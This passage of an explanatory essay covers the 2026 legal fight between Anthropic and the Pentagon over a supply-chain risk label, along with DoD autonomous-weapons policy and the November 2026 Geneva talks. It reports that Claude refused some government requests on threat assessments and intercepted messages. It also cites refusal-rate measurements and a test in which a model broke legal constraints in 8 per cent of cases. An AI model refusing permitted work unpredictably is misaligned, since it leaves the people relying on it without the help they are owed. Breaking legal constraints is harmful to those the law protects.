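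The dispute became public in February 2026, when Hegseth and President Trump accused the company of endangering national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that on 3 March, Hegseth barred the company's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws.

Anthropic argued that today's best models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon argued that commanders couldn't be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it, and feared that people could die if it refused during an operation. It cited Claude's refusal of some government requests, including ones about threat assessments and intercepted messages describing violence, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

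The courts have so far given each side a victory, because the two laws differ.

- **California, August 2026:** Judge Rita Lin ruled against the Pentagon. The law in her case concerns adversaries who might sabotage government systems, and she found no adequate case that Anthropic was one. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
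- **Washington, 25 September 2026:** The federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the other law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in words that ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, because she thought this law also required malice.

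The Pentagon's spokesman said that the September ruling "completely validates the Department's position". Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's rule gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, Morse thought a rehearing likely, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Unless the company wins a rehearing or the ruling is overturned in some other way, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling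 doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

The Pentagon worries about refusals for the same reason that any commander would worry about a robot that refuses unpredictably. The worry is serious, and the refusal rates that FitzGerald and colleagues measured support it, although they tested public models and not Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security work. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic later resolved the refusals that the court cited. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, but the court's majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

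The worry applies less to Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons. Anthropic stated that limit openly, so a commander could plan around it, and the Pentagon could buy another company's model for such weapons. A contract restriction doesn't stop a gun mid-battle unless the maker has also trained the model to enforce it.

Anthropic's claim about reliability also has some support. In Li and colleagues' tests, even the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, broke the law in 8 per cent of the cases where a legal constraint applied. That rate would be alarming in a weapon that fired without human approval, though the Pentagon could reply that human officers might do no better.

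"All lawful uses" is itself a limit, since it rules out crimes. But it doesn't restrict the area, times or class of targets, as a mission does, and it allows fully autonomous weapons because neither American nor international law bans them as a class. The limit also depends on who decides what is lawful. Under the Bush administration's narrow definition of torture, a contractor bound to "all lawful uses" would have had no contractual ground to object to practices that definition allowed.

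On the other side, it is odd for a company to decide how a democracy may defend itself. Voters can't remove Anthropic's managers as they can a president, and the managers can't see most of the secret information relevant to an operation. Their limits are also not very secure, because a company that needs money may relax its terms, or lose the contract to a rival that never had any. A company's refusal can keep one product out of a weapon, but limiting every army's robots requires rules that bind the armies themselves.

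### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The Pentagon already has a rule, Directive 3000.09, which neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve each attack. It requires tests, limits on time and area, and "appropriate" human judgment, which Deveraux's four principles try to define more precisely. Senior officials must also review and approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before the department begins to develop them, and again before it fields them. Some supervised defences, such as guns that protect ships from missiles, are exempt from these reviews, and the deputy defence secretary can waive them when there is an urgent military need.

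These requirements are stricter than "all lawful uses", because a lawful weapon can still fail the tests or the review. But the directive is the department's own policy, not a law passed by Congress, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

In June 2026, the White House memorandum NSPM-11 ordered a review of the directive, which may lead to a rewrite. The review's 90-day deadline fell no later than the end of September. It is unclear whether a new directive has followed, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the Pentagon requires. If an update shortened the tests or dropped the limit on area, the colonel's drone could lose its boundary without any change in the laws of war.

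### Geneva, November 2026

A treaty would be harder for one government to rewrite. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026), but no treaty deals with them specifically. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

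Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding text, according to Khaama Press. The proposal did not win consensus. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. On the last night, it reports, delegates argued for hours over a few words and finished after four in the morning. They settled on the two-year mandate for the experts.

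The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN vote the month before. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

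The content of a treaty would matter as much as its legal force. The Red Cross has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people. If the robot on the bridge chose its own targets, that ban would forbid using it to fire at enemy soldiers, however carefully its captain had written the mission. The colonel's drone attacks tanks, so states could still use it under restrictions, which might well resemble her limits on area and time. Such a treaty would therefore leave the hardest judgements about people, such as whether a man is surrendering, mostly to human soldiers, though a crew climbing out of a tank with their hands up would still depend on the drone to hold its fire.

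Because any of the 128 parties can block an agreement, some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Such talks can produce a stronger text more quickly, but the states with the most advanced weapons may ignore it. Campaigners and sympathetic governments used such talks to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and the United States, Russia and Israel have never joined that treaty.
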